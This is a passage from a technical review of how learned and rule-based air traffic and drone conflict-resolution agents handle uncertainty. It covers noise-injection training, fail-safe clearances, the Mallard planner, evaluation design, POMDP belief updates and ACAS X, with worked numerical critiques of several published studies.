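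Neither number has a pass threshold. Pepper and colleagues concede that such distances are hard to interpret and suggest that regulators could set thresholds in future.

Even a perfect match in descent time would not prove that the generated descents follow the same path as real ones. Two aircraft could descend 20,000 feet from the same altitude in ten minutes, one at a steady 2,000 feet a minute and the other at 1,000 feet a minute for five minutes and then at 3,000. Halfway through, their altitudes would differ by 5,000 feet. The generated speed curves are also smoother than the real ones, because the few typical deviations in the model cannot reproduce every short change of speed.

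These distance measures can also hide errors on rare flights, which is a more serious gap. If the model left out the slowest 5 per cent of descents but reproduced the others perfectly, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance would be only 0.05, much better than the measured 0.158. A Wasserstein distance of 31.8 seconds could mean that every flight is off by 31.8 seconds, or that nine in ten match exactly and the tenth is off by more than five minutes. A safety assessment depends heavily on which is true. A match across all flights also does not establish that the model is right for a particular airline, or that it makes two neighbouring aircraft vary together when they fly through the same wind.

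The twin can also run in a "mean mode", which uses the average curves to produce one most likely flight. To test these predictions, Pepper and colleagues started simulations from a week of real traffic in July 2019, gave the aircraft the clearances that controllers had issued, and compared the simulated flights with the real ones. The table gives the mean absolute errors for descending 737-800s.

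| Quantity | Twin in mean mode | BADA | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 16.77 knots | 22.95 knots | 27% |
| Descent rate | 566 ft/min | 1,009 ft/min | 44% |

Fitting the model to local data clearly helped, but the remaining error is large. A descent rate that is wrong by 566 feet a minute in the same direction for two minutes puts the predicted altitude off by more than 1,100 feet. The test also used the ERA5 wind for both models. In operation, a predictor would have only a wind forecast, so its errors would probably be larger.

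The twin does not yet use an aircraft's recent track to refine its model of that aircraft, which Pepper and colleagues name as a limit on short-term accuracy. The twin therefore treats some uncertainty as irreducible, although a controller watching an aircraft climb slowly would soon notice.

The twin also reproduces 31 exercises from NATS's training college, using a separate aircraft model tuned to the college's simulator. Instructors judged that position differences below 2.5 miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically would hardly affect the conflicts in the exercises. The average differences were well below both limits in every exercise. This shows that the twin closely matches the college's simulator, which matters for the controller-style exams that agents take in it, but it is not evidence about real aircraft.

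### Learning a detour that the aircraft will not fly exactly

An agent can learn to allow for aircraft responding imperfectly to its instructions if its training rewards depend on what the aircraft then do. Pham, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained an agent this way in *A Machine Learning Approach for Conflict Resolution in Dense Traffic Scenarios*. The agent resolves conflicts with a path stretch, in which an aircraft turns off its route, flies straight to a return point and then heads for the original end of its route.

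Each test took place in a circle with a radius of 50 miles, containing 2 to 15 aircraft flying at 400 knots. The agent controlled one of them, which was on course to pass within 5 miles of another in four to eight minutes. The rest of the traffic was initially clear of the agent's aircraft. The agent could not change altitude or speed, and the other aircraft held their courses.

The agent chooses when to turn and where to put the return point. It tries turning times 30 seconds apart. For each one, a neural network called the actor moves the return point across the map in up to ten steps of limited size. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward the result would earn. The agent then selects the turning time and return point with the highest estimate. During training, the critic learns from the rewards, and the actor learns to make moves the critic rates higher.

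A manoeuvre that keeps all aircraft at least 5 miles away earns up to 100 points, scoring higher the closer the turn and the return point are to the place of the original conflict. Otherwise, it earns none of these points. Before calculating the reward, the simulator randomly shifts the locations of the turn and the return point. These shifts tend to be larger when the turn is further ahead or the leg to the return point is longer, so the agent can gain by turning early and keeping the detour short.

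The uncertainty level σ sets the size of the shifts, at 0, 2, 5 or 10 per cent. These are not percentages of failed manoeuvres. Pham and colleagues define the variance of the return point's shift as σ times the length of the leg. For a 20-mile leg at the 10 per cent level, the variance is 2, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 miles in each direction. (If they meant the standard deviation itself, as the notation might suggest, it would be 2 miles.)

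With no uncertainty, the agent succeeded in about 99 per cent of conflicts with 2 aircraft and 98 per cent with 15. At 10 per cent uncertainty, the rates were about 91 and 81 per cent. Pham and colleagues give no success rates in their text for the intermediate levels, but they report the variance of the scores. With 2 aircraft, it was about 2.8 times its noise-free value at 2 per cent uncertainty, 4 times at 5 per cent and 5 times at 10 per cent.

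Success required a reward above 40, so a manoeuvre that kept the aircraft apart but strayed too far counted as a failure. The 19 per cent of failures in the hardest case are therefore not all losses of separation, and the published rates do not distinguish the two kinds of failure.

Adding aircraft hardly mattered without noise, but it lowered performance by ten percentage points at the highest noise level. Pham and colleagues explain this with maps of the safe return points. As traffic is added, the safe region breaks up into small, separate areas, and a shift of a mile or two is more likely to carry the aircraft out of a small area than a large one. A noise test with only two aircraft would have missed most of this effect.

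The agent's observation included the exact value of σ, but a deployed agent would have to estimate how precisely aircraft are following instructions that day. The agent also learned to always turn right, even where a left turn would have been better. Noise affected only its own aircraft, while the others flew exactly as predicted, so the results probably understate the difficulty of real traffic.

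*Deep Reinforcement Learning based Path Stretch Vector Resolution in Dense Traffic* describes a similar two-stage algorithm, with a success rate in dense traffic of at least 95 per cent under low uncertainty and at least 87 per cent under medium uncertainty. These labels may not match the 2019 percentages, so the results do not show whether the method improved. The later paper also identified uncertainty as the factor that affected performance most.

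### Clearances that stay safe without another instruction

Carvell and colleagues explain that human controllers training in the UK learn to issue clearances that keep aircraft separated even if no further instruction follows. These fail-safe clearances protect against a blocked frequency, a radio failure or a controller whose attention is elsewhere. This habit is stricter than choosing the plan with the best expected result.

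A climb through another aircraft's altitude shows the difference. Aircraft A is at 28,000 feet, and its pilot wants to climb to 36,000. Aircraft B is level at 32,000 feet, 65 miles away and flying straight towards A. Each flies at 450 knots, so the gap closes by 15 miles a minute and falls to 5 miles after four minutes. By then, A must be at 33,000 feet or higher.

If A climbs at the average rate for its type, say 1,500 feet a minute, it passes 33,000 feet after 3 minutes 20 seconds, and the plan works with 40 seconds to spare. If A is heavy and climbs at only 1,100 feet a minute, it is at 32,400 feet when the gap reaches 5 miles, just 400 feet above B. The loss of separation lasts about half a minute, until A reaches 33,000 feet, by which time it has passed B.

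Aircraft A needs a climb rate of at least 1,250 feet a minute. If climb rates for such aircraft are normally distributed around 1,500 with a standard deviation of 200, about one climb in ten is too slow. A pilot delay of 30 seconds raises the required rate to about 1,430, which makes more than one in three climbs too slow. An agent that predicts only the average climb would approve the plan in both cases.

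The fail-safe alternative is to clear A to 31,000 feet first. A then stays at least 1,000 feet below B however fast it climbs, even if the radio fails. Once the two have passed and are 5 miles apart again, the controller clears A to 36,000 feet. At the average climb rate, A spends about 2 minutes 40 seconds level at 31,000 feet, which uses some extra fuel and requires an extra radio call.

This clearance removes the dependence on climb rate, but not on communication. If the pilot hears 33,000 feet instead of 31,000, A will climb through B's altitude unless the controller catches the mistake in the readback. A third aircraft at 31,000 feet could also conflict with A later, so whether a clearance is fail-safe depends on all the traffic and on how far ahead one looks.

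The rewards used by Brittain and Wei do not penalize putting aircraft in a position that is safe only if the next instruction arrives. An agent that decides every 12 seconds can come to depend on those later instructions. The UK twin records indicators of "assured safety" as well as actual losses of separation, so developers could measure this dependence separately.

### Testing a plan before issuing it

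Mallard, the agent in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), accounts for possible loss of communication when it chooses a plan. It follows rules drawn from controllers' expertise rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and it simulates each plan in the UK twin before issuing any clearance. It is relevant to learned agents because it explicitly handles uncertainty in how plans are carried out, which a trained policy has to learn to handle from experience.

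Mallard is meant for airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 miles to either side, so the two lanes are 7 miles apart. If two aircraft meet head-on, each can move to the lane on its own left. If both stay within 1 mile of their lanes, they pass at least 5 miles apart regardless of timing. Wind then affects an aircraft's arrival time at a point much more than its path.

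Kent and colleagues treat the 1-mile limit as a guarantee. The navigation standard they cite, RNAV 1, requires aircraft to stay within that limit for 95 per cent of flight time, so larger deviations are possible. Jamming or spoofing could also affect several aircraft in the same area at once.

For each aircraft, Mallard begins with the most efficient plan, ignoring other traffic. The aircraft follows its route, climbs to its preferred altitude and descends as late as it can. The plan is a chain of actions, each with a condition that triggers it and another that marks its completion. For example, an aircraft that has turned to avoid another returns to its route when the two are more than 5 miles apart, rather than at a fixed time. If a headwind delays the encounter, the aircraft turns back later and the plan still makes sense.

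Such triggers work well despite traffic noise but depend on accurate surveillance. With the older long-range radars described earlier, the actual distance could easily be 4.2 miles when the display shows 5, and the aircraft would turn back too soon.

Mallard simulates all the plans together up to an hour ahead, including aircraft due to enter within 15 minutes. It repeats the simulation with varied winds, varied aircraft performance and delayed pilot responses. It also simulates 15 minutes without communication, in which every aircraft continues on its last clearance, which amounts to a fail-safe check. A's climb through B's altitude would pass this check at the average climb rate, because A needs no further instruction. Only the simulations with a slower climb would reveal the problem.

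If a simulation contains a conflict, Mallard searches for a repair:

1. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by the two aircraft's vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed, which gives 36 classes.
2. It looks up a ranked list of solutions for that class. The general order is to use parallel lanes, then to send one aircraft lower, then higher, then to let the two exchange altitudes while apart, and then to match their speeds so that one trails the other.
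3. It inserts the highest-ranked solution into the affected part of the two plans and simulates the whole sector again.
4. If conflicts remain, it moves on to the earliest of them. If it runs out of solutions or reaches its limit of three successive repairs, it undoes the latest repair and tries the next solution on that list.

The search ends with the first complete plan that passes. To prevent the search from looping, Mallard may not reverse a change, such as a move to the right, until the aircraft have passed each other. If no plan passes, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and alerts a human controller. Kent and colleagues count this outcome as a failure in their tests.

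The limit of three repairs could be too low for busy traffic. The published algorithm would fail if four separate conflicts arose within the hour, unless one repair happened to resolve two of them. Kent and colleagues chose the limit during testing and say it can be higher, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly. With five solutions per conflict, a limit of three can already require up to 155 further simulations of the sector, each under several sets of conditions.

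It is unclear whether Mallard can run fast enough. It is supposed to repeat its whole cycle every few seconds, but the twin, at 50 times real time, needs 72 seconds to simulate one hour of a single sector. Mallard would need a much faster simulator or many running in parallel, and Kent and colleagues list parallel evaluation as future work.

The check is also limited by the number and range of flights it samples. A plan that passes 100 independent random simulations could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the aircraft model rarely generates the slowest climbs, running more simulations will not reveal the plans that would fail in those climbs.

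The evidence for Mallard is preliminary. UK controllers and instructors who went through example scenarios found that its logic broadly matched their own. In early tests on a small number of training exercises, Mallard resolved conflicts without creating new ones. Kent and colleagues have not yet published separation rates, computing times or a comparison with human controllers.

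## Training and testing with random noise

The simplest way to prepare an agent for imperfect data is noise injection, which means adding random errors to its observations during training. At each step, the simulator moves the aircraft, draws a random error for each reported position and gives the agent the altered observation. The reward still depends on the true positions, so the agent is penalized for a loss of separation even if its observation showed the aircraft safely apart.

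### What a policy learns from noisy observations

When reports contain errors, many different states can produce the same observation. The policy with the highest expected reward takes all of these states into account. For an observation o, it chooses the action a that maximizes

E[Q(s, a) | o],

where s is the true state and Q(s, a) is the expected total of future rewards if the agent takes action a in that state. A nominal policy has trained only on observations that match the state, so it acts as if o were exact.

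Suppose two drones must stay at least 100 metres apart, and each drone's measured position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 30 metres along each axis, so the error in their relative position has a standard deviation of 42 metres. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for a loss of separation and 0.05 for the delay caused by a manoeuvre that reliably prevents one. Manoeuvring therefore lowers the expected penalty whenever the probability of a loss exceeds 5 per cent. With exact data, the agent should manoeuvre only if the predicted passing distance is below 100 metres, but with noisy data it should manoeuvre at predicted distances up to about 170 metres. If all passing distances in this range are equally common, two drones that appear to be passing 170 metres apart have a 5 per cent chance of really passing within 100. The agent learns the extra 70 metres from the penalties,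 just as it would learn a wider margin for uncertain climbs.

### Choosing the errors

Training errors are often drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which rarely produces large errors. If the standard deviation is 10 metres along each axis, a position error of more than 60 metres occurs about once in 66 million draws. An agent trained on that distribution would almost never encounter the 60-metre multipath errors that occur in cities. A uniform distribution up to a fixed limit produces large errors much more often, but none beyond the limit.

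Developers also decide how long each error lasts. If the simulator draws a fresh error at every step, the next observation usually corrects the last one, and an agent can learn not to react strongly when a neighbour appears to jump sideways. This does not protect against a constant bias, and it is harmful if the jump is the start of a real turn. To prepare an agent for biases, developers can have the simulator draw one error per aircraft at the start of a run and either keep it constant or let it drift slowly.

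Designers must also choose whether to apply the noise to the neighbours' positions, the agent's own position or both. Many observations include quantities calculated from positions, such as the distance at the closest approach. The simulator has to recalculate these from the noisy positions. Otherwise, the agent could work out the true position from them and would learn to rely on information it will not have in operation. The simulator should apply delays when it executes the agent's actions and wind when it moves the aircraft.

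Missing reports are a different problem, since the agent has to act without a measurement. Errors designed to mislead the policy also need separate treatment, because random sampling rarely produces them.

### The two-by-two design

To measure the effect of training with noise, researchers need to compare two policies that differ only in whether they were trained with noise, and test each one with and without noise.

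| | Tested on exact observations | Tested on noisy observations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact observations | A | B |
| Trained on noisy observations | C | D |

If each letter stands for the rate of losses of separation, B − A is how much noise raises the rate for a nominal policy, and B − D is how much noise training lowers it when there is noise. C − A is how much noise training raises the rate when the data are good.

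A study that reports only A and D cannot separate the harm caused by noise from the benefit of training with it. If A is 0.5 losses per run and D is 0.8, noise training may have had no effect (if B is also 0.8) or may have prevented most of the added losses (if B is 2). A study that reports only A and B shows how well a nominal policy copes with noise, but not whether training could improve it.

The comparison also needs the same traffic in all four cells and several training runs per policy. Two policies trained under identical conditions can perform differently just because their random starting points differed.

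### Airliners with position errors, wind and delays

*Lateral and Vertical Air Traffic Control Under Uncertainty Using Reinforcement Learning* (Badea, Groot and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test with airliners and reports only the A and D cells. The test used one shared policy to steer 10 aircraft to random destinations while keeping them 5 nautical miles apart. For each aircraft, the policy observed the two closest others. Every 5 seconds, it could turn the aircraft by up to 22.5 degrees and change its speed within a range of 400 to 500 knots. Heading and speed changes took effect instantly. Badea and colleagues call this unrealistic but chose it to measure the method's maximum potential.

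They added three disturbances:

- At each step, the reported position of a surrounding aircraft could shift by up to 500 metres in a random direction. The agent's own position stayed exact.
- Each run had a uniform wind of up to 30 metres per second (58 knots) from a random direction.
- Each action could start up to 3 seconds late.

The position errors and delays each occurred with a probability of 50 or 100 per cent per step. Badea and colleagues trained a separate policy for each condition and tested it in the same condition. The first and last columns below contain their results, averaged over 100 runs. The middle column is calculated from those results.

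| Condition | Losses of separation per run | Difference from no noise, in standard errors | Steps until all aircraft arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.52 | – | 248.07 |
| Position error at 50%, with wind | 0.48 | −0.4 | 248.85 |
| Position error at 100%, with wind | 0.79 | 2.4 | 250.76 |
| Delay at 50% | 0.78 | 2.3 | 248.39 |
| Delay at 100% | 0.83 | 2.7 | 243.86 |

The standard errors assume that losses of separation are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Over 100 runs, 0.52 and 0.48 correspond to 52 and 48 losses. The difference of 4 has a standard error of √(52 + 48) = 10, so chance could easily explain it. Badea and colleagues suggest that position errors might make the policy defend earlier, or might help two aircraft meeting head-on to turn away from each other. Both are possible, but the results don't show a clear improvement.

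The increase to 0.79 corresponds to 27 more losses of separation, with a standard error of about 11.4. Chance is a less likely explanation here, but the calculation probably overstates the evidence. If a loss that lasts several steps is counted more than once, the totals vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. The table also gives only one average per condition, without the spread between repeated training runs.

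The disturbances were mild. An offset of 500 metres is 5.4 per cent of the separation minimum. Starting a 22.5-degree turn 3 seconds late puts an aircraft flying at 450 knots about 270 metres from where it would have been. Pilots may take far longer than 3 seconds to respond to a radio call. The wind was the same everywhere, so it added the same velocity to every aircraft and would not have changed the relative movement of two aircraft on steady headings.

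Small position errors may still have mattered because the policy left little margin. In most losses of separation in the noise-free tests, the aircraft were between 4 and 5 miles apart at their closest. With so many encounters near the limit, a shift of a few hundred metres can push some of them across it. The tests do not show whether the position errors had this effect, because every test with position errors also included wind.

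Badea and colleagues conclude that the policy is robust and can maintain safe separation under uncertainty, citing an average of fewer than one loss of separation per run. A run lasted about 20 minutes, so the average of 0.52 losses with perfect data amounts to one about every 40 minutes, and the average of 0.83 with noise amounts to one about every 25 minutes. Neither rate is safe by the standards of air traffic control. Badea and colleagues describe the paper as exploratory, and its results support the narrower conclusion that training still works when the simulator contains mild noise. Without the other two cells, the results do not establish whether a nominal policy would have done worse.

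### Density as a form of traffic noise

More traffic reduced performance far more than any of these disturbances. When Badea and colleagues took the policy trained on 10 aircraft and tested it on 20, without adding noise, losses of separation rose from 0.52 to 7.22 per run.

Some of that increase was unavoidable. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so if each pair had remained equally risky, losses would have risen to about 2.2 per run. The observed rate was more than three times that, so the policy also handled its encounters worse. One likely reason is that it observed only the two closest aircraft, which can be too few when several conflicts arise together. A policy trained on 20 aircraft had 1.48 losses per run, but it could also change altitude, so the comparison is not exact. (The altitude option is unlikely to explain the improvement. With 10 aircraft, the policy that had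 it averaged 0.88 losses per run, and with 20 it still relied mainly on heading and speed.)

In *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024) tested policies for drones at traffic densities different from those used in training. The drones flew in 16 layers, each 50 feet thick and reserved for a range of headings. The policy controlled only the drones climbing or descending through the layers, and the others flew straight without avoiding other drones. A loss of separation meant coming within 50 metres of another drone in the same layer. The study included no sensor noise.

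Groot and colleagues trained policies at 25, 300 and 2,000 drones per square nautical mile and tested them at densities from 25 to 300. The highest training density is unrealistic, with drones in the same layer typically only about 165 metres apart. The policy trained at 2,000 still had the lowest rate of losses at most test densities. The policy trained at 25 did badly in dense traffic, where it climbed and descended more slowly. Groot and colleagues suggest that it had learned to wait for a gap, which works only when the layers are nearly empty.

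They attribute the benefit of training in dense traffic to the data. Losses of separation are rare in light traffic, so most training steps there contain nothing useful about avoiding them. Dense traffic produces more conflicts, including more that involve several aircraft at once.

Training in denser traffic does not always work better. In *Self-organized free-flight arrival for urban air mobility* (Waltz, Okhrin and Schultz, 2024), agents made no meaningful progress when training began with 25 aircraft, but learned well when the number of aircraft started at 3 to 8 and rose in stages to between 15 and 25. Even when trained at the density that worked best, the policy of Groot and colleagues had more severe losses of separation in light traffic, at 25 and 50 drones per square nautical mile, than at higher densities.

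Extra traffic gives the agent more conflicts to learn from, whereas extra sensor noise removes information from every observation. The benefits of extra traffic therefore do not justify training with far more sensor noise than developers expect. Groot and colleagues did not test the effect of noise.

### A nominal drone policy under position noise

Waltz and colleagues also measured how well a policy performs under noise it was not trained on. Their drones arrive at a vertiport, a landing site for air taxis, and circle it until their turn to land. The airspace has a radius of 800 metres, and the central landing zone has a radius of 200 metres. The drones fly at 10 to 16 metres per second, cannot hover and can turn by at most 5 degrees per second. It counts as an incident when two drones come within 100 metres of each other, and as an accident when they come within 10 metres.

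Waltz and colleagues do not describe adding position noise during training. For the tests, they added a new Gaussian error to every aircraft's position each second, with a standard deviation of 10, 20 or 100 metres along each axis. They calculated all distances, angles and collision risks from the noisy positions. They tested each noise level with 5 to 30 aircraft per run, the same range as in the noise-free tests. An aircraft could enter only through a gate with no other aircraft within 300 metres.

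With position errors of 10 and 20 metres, the drones still flew smoothly and safety stayed high. Incidents increased only at 100 metres, where accidents also occurred. At that level, the error in the relative position of two drones has a standard deviation of 141 metres along each axis, more than the incident distance. Waltz and colleagues regard this as an extreme case with little practical relevance.

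Waltz and colleagues credit the result mainly to the network's memory. The recurrent network processes the two previous observations along with the current one, so it can partly average out independent errors. However, averaging three independent errors reduces their spread by only about 40 per cent, and Waltz and colleagues did not run the same noise tests on a network without memory.

The reward may have contributed at least as much. Its collision penalty starts to grow when another drone comes within about 500 metres, and in a noise-free demonstration with 12 drones, none came within 300 metres of another. At the 20-metre noise level, the relative position error has a standard deviation of 28 metres, which is small compared with a 300-metre gap, so a policy that keeps drones that far apart has little to gain from noise training.

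The tests used only position errors that were independent from one second to the next, and the agents received accurate speeds and headings. The tests did not include persistent errors, such as a multipath bias of 20 metres lasting a minute. Waltz and colleagues also flew the policy on five 27-gram drones without retraining it, but a camera system measured the drones' positions, so that experiment did not test satellite navigation errors either.

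### A geometric method as a benchmark

A learned policy is worth its complexity only if it does better than a simpler method. For drones, researchers often compare learned policies with Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), which treats two conflicting aircraft like electric charges that repel each other.

MVP first predicts where the aircraft will be at their closest approach. If they will be too close, it changes their velocities to move them apart along the line between those predicted positions. Each change is roughly the extra separation needed divided by the time until closest approach. For example, if two drones must stay 50 metres apart and will pass 20 metres apart in 10 seconds, each adds about 3 metres per second away from the other. One drone's change would be enough, so having both change adds a margin.

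With exact data, the two drones always move in opposite directions, so they need no communication to coordinate. Position errors can break this coordination. Suppose the drones are on course to pass 5 metres apart, and each receives the other's position with an independent sideways error with a standard deviation of 30 metres. Each has a 43 per cent chance of placing the other on the wrong side. In almost half of such encounters, exactly one drone makes this mistake and both swerve the same way.

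MVP can recover because it repeats the calculation as new reports arrive. Rahman, Vlaskin and colleagues tested it in *Autonomous Separation in U-Space* (2024), using encounters between two drones with a 50-metre separation minimum and Gaussian position errors at the 30-metre accuracy level of the European drone broadcast standard. They ran 500 simulations for every combination of 360 headings and four speeds. MVP prevented a loss of separation in 98.5 per cent of conflicts. In the rest, the closest distance between the drones averaged about 44 metres.

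MVP also did slightly better than velocity obstacle methods, which work out the set of velocities that would lead to a loss of separation and choose the nearest velocity outside it. That velocity is only just safe, while MVP usually makes a somewhat larger change. MVP's overall rate was 98.5 per cent, against 98.3 per cent for the better velocity obstacle method, but that method's rate fell to 94 per cent in some encounters at shallow angles. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) attributes MVP's greater robustness to its explicit maximization of the distance at the closest approach.

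In the same 2025 work, noise reduces the probability of detecting a loss of separation to below 50 per cent when the loss is due exactly at the end of the method's look-ahead period. This probability changes as the aircraft get closer, and every new report provides another chance to detect the loss. A single missed detection therefore matters less than an error that persists from report to report.

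### Drone policies trained with and without noise

Vlaskin and colleagues trained two drone policies, one with Gaussian noise on the observed positions and one without, and compared both with MVP. The studies by Badea and Waltz did not make this comparison. The two policies differed little in losses of separation, and both consistently had fewer than MVP. The policies mostly resolved conflicts by changing speed while staying on course.

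This is the most direct evidence here on training with noise, and it suggests that the training added little in that setting. The evidence applies to Gaussian position errors, which a policy can tolerate much more easily than a lasting bias.

Only the increase in losses from exact to noisy data measures robustness to noise, but Vlaskin and colleagues infer better robustness from a lower number of losses under noise. If a policy goes from 10 losses to 20 when noise is added, and MVP goes from 30 to 33, the policy is safer in both cases but noise has harmed it more. MVP therefore also needs a test with both exact and noisy data.

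Traffic density can affect which method is safer, even without noise. In a 2024 study, Groot and colleagues compared policies trained and tested at the same density with a method derived from MVP. The table gives losses of separation per 1,000 climbs or descents.

| Drones per square nautical mile | MVP-based method | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
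| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 |

The learned policy had almost twice as many losses of separation as MVP in light traffic and 30 per cent fewer in the densest traffic. The results in between do not follow a smooth trend, so an advantage over MVP at one density is weak evidence of an advantage at another.

Position noise had a small effect in the work by Vlaskin and colleagues, but this may not hold for other disturbances. In *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations*, Fremond, Xu and colleagues study drones and air taxis that operate under degraded conditions and share the airspace with uncooperative traffic and crewed commercial aircraft. Training with neighbours that never give way could matter more than training with position noise, because such a neighbour changes which manoeuvre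 is right, while a small random position error often does not.

### Why the benefit can be small and what it costs

Noise training can change a policy's behaviour only if the errors are large enough to change the best action. In the earlier example, the drone agent should manoeuvre at apparent passing distances of up to 170 metres instead of 100. If the offsets used by Badea and colleagues are evenly spread in size between 0 and 500 metres, the same calculation raises the distance from 5 nautical miles to about 5.2, an increase of less than 4 per cent. A nominal policy that leaves slightly more room than it needs would already have that margin.

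Frequent decisions also reduce the effect of independent errors. If one observation leads to a poor choice, the next one arrives seconds later with a different error, and the agent can correct that choice. An agent that can issue only one clearance every few minutes would not have this protection.

Nominal training may also include some disturbance. Badea and colleagues, like Groot and colleagues, used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy's actions so that the policy explores more alternatives. In the 2022 study, all the aircraft shared the policy, so each one trained among neighbours that sometimes acted unpredictably. This could teach the policy some tolerance of surprises, although neither study tested that explanation.

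At the other extreme, very large errors leave the agent little information to act on. If the relative position error is larger than the separation minimum, as in the 100-metre test by Waltz and colleagues, training cannot recover the true positions. The agent can only keep a much larger distance from other aircraft, which may be impossible in dense traffic. Noise training can therefore help most when errors are large enough to affect the agent's decisions but small enough for the observations to remain useful.

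A larger safety margin leads to extra manoeuvring. If passing distances are evenly spread, a drone that reacts at 170 metres manoeuvres 70 per cent more often than one that reacts at 100 metres, and most of the additional manoeuvres are unnecessary. In crowded airspace, each manoeuvre can also create a new conflict with a third aircraft. Badea and colleagues warn that a policy trained to expect position errors may keep larger distances, and so use more time and fuel. In their own tests, with wind and with position errors at every step, the last aircraft arrived only about 13 seconds later in a run of roughly 20 minutes. Small errors justify only a small margin, so larger errors could cause much longer delays.

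As an alternative, Badea and colleagues propose using a separate machine learning model to give the policy better estimates of the other aircraft's positions. In the drone example, reducing the relative position error from 42 to 14 metres would lower the distance at which the agent should manoeuvre from 170 to about 123 metres. This would remove two thirds of the additional manoeuvres without making a loss of separation more likely. The approach would work best against errors that vary from report to report, and the agent would still need a margin for a constant bias in one drone's reports.

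## Deciding with missing or partial information

Noise training prepares an agent for errors in its current observation. When a report is missing, or omits decisive information such as a nearby aircraft's plan to turn, the agent has to rely on earlier reports and on how aircraft usually behave. Probability theory has a method for combining the two. The collision avoidance system ACAS X approximates this method, while learned agents mostly use simpler ones.

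### States, observations and beliefs

Researchers usually formulate reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the actions, the rewards R(s, a), the discount factor γ and the transition probabilities T(s′|s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. This formulation assumes that the agent observes the state directly.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops this assumption. The agent receives an observation o instead, and O(o|s′) is the probability of that observation when the true state is s′. The error models described earlier are examples of O. (A slowly varying bias has to be part of the state, because each error depends on the one before.)

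The agent then works with a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it calculates a new belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′) Σₛ T(s′|s, a) b(s).

The sum predicts the new state from the old belief. The factor O then raises the probability of states in which the observation is likely, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. If T and O are correct, the belief contains everything in the past observations that matters for the decision.

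A simple rule is to choose the action with the highest belief-weighted value, Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a). Suppose an intruder is on course to pass clear with probability 0.8 and to cause a conflict with probability 0.2.

| Action | Value if it passes clear | Value if it conflicts | Belief-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 0 | −100 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) = −20 |
| Turn | −5 | −5 | −5 |

An agent that acts on the most likely state holds its course, because the intruder will probably pass clear. It would turn if it instead weighted the values by the probability it assigns to each state, because with these values turning is better whenever the probability of a conflict exceeds 5 per cent.

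New reports change the decision. Suppose that at each step, an intruder on a clear path has a 2 per cent chance of turning onto a conflicting one, and that none turns back. The predicted probability of a conflict rises from 20 to 21.6 per cent. The next report then shows the intruder drifting away, which happens with probability 0.7 if it is passing clear and 0.1 if it is not. The probability of a conflict falls to

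(0.1 × 0.216) / (0.1 × 0.216 + 0.7 × 0.784) = 0.038,

so the agent should hold its course. If the following report goes missing, and reports go missing equally often in every state, the update consists of the prediction alone. The probability rises to 5.7 per cent, and the agent should turn. An agent that simply reused the last report would hold.

The belief-weighted rule can keep delaying a turn until the last chance, because Q(s, a) assumes that the agent will know the true state from the next step on. The table assumes that this is the last chance to turn. If the agent can also turn ten seconds later for a penalty of 6, the value of holding in a conflict is −6 instead of −100. Holding then has a belief-weighted value of −1.2 and beats turning. If the next report doesn't show whether there is a conflict, the same calculation favours waiting again. An exact POMDP solution avoids this by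 calculating values for beliefs instead of states, but it is feasible only for problems much smaller than air traffic.

### How ACAS X uses the idea

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system as a last resort in case separation fails. It works independently of air traffic control and gives the pilots resolution advisories, which are instructions such as "climb" or "descend". The current system, TCAS II, follows hard-coded rules. At least 25,000 aircraft carry it, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). The FAA has funded research on a successor family, ACAS X, since 2009.

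Most of the calculation for ACAS X takes place before any flight. Developers specify a probabilistic model of how aircraft will move, along with costs for collisions and for undesirable advisories, such as those that reverse an earlier one or disrupt a flight that was in little danger. Dynamic programming then finds the best action in every modelled state. It works backwards from the end of an encounter, where the outcome is known, using

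Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s′|s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it can lead to, assuming the agent takes the best action in each state. These values form a lookup table.

In flight, the system collects measurements from several sources about once a second. A tracker combines them with a model of each sensor's errors to produce the belief, a probability distribution over the positions and velocities of the aircraft. The system uses the belief to weight the values in the table and selects the best action, which is usually to do nothing.

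The calculation therefore accounts for sensor errors during flight, through the tracker. In principle, a new sensor requires a new error model but not a new table, whereas developers would have to retrain a network trained with noise if its sensor errors changed substantially.

Tables quickly become too large. Five variables with 50 values each produce 312.5 million combinations, and four more variables for a second intruder would multiply that by 6.25 million. Slides from Stanford University's SISL laboratory describe a way to avoid this by splitting the encounter into pairs of aircraft and adding up the pairwise values, but the sum can favour the wrong action. Suppose two intruders each have a 4 per cent chance of conflict, with the values from the example. Adding the pairs gives −8 for holding and −10 for turning, so the agent holds. But if a single turn avoids both intruders, turning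 has a value of −5 and is the better choice.

ACAS X is an optimised system, not a learned agent in the sense used here. Dynamic programming calculates every entry in its table from a model of aircraft and pilots, so no entry depends on whether a simulated flight passed through that state, and developers can inspect them all. Reinforcement learning estimates values from simulated runs, and the network has to generalise to situations that those runs rarely or never contained. The quality of the table still depends on the accuracy of its model, just as the quality of a learned policy depends on the accuracy of its simulator.

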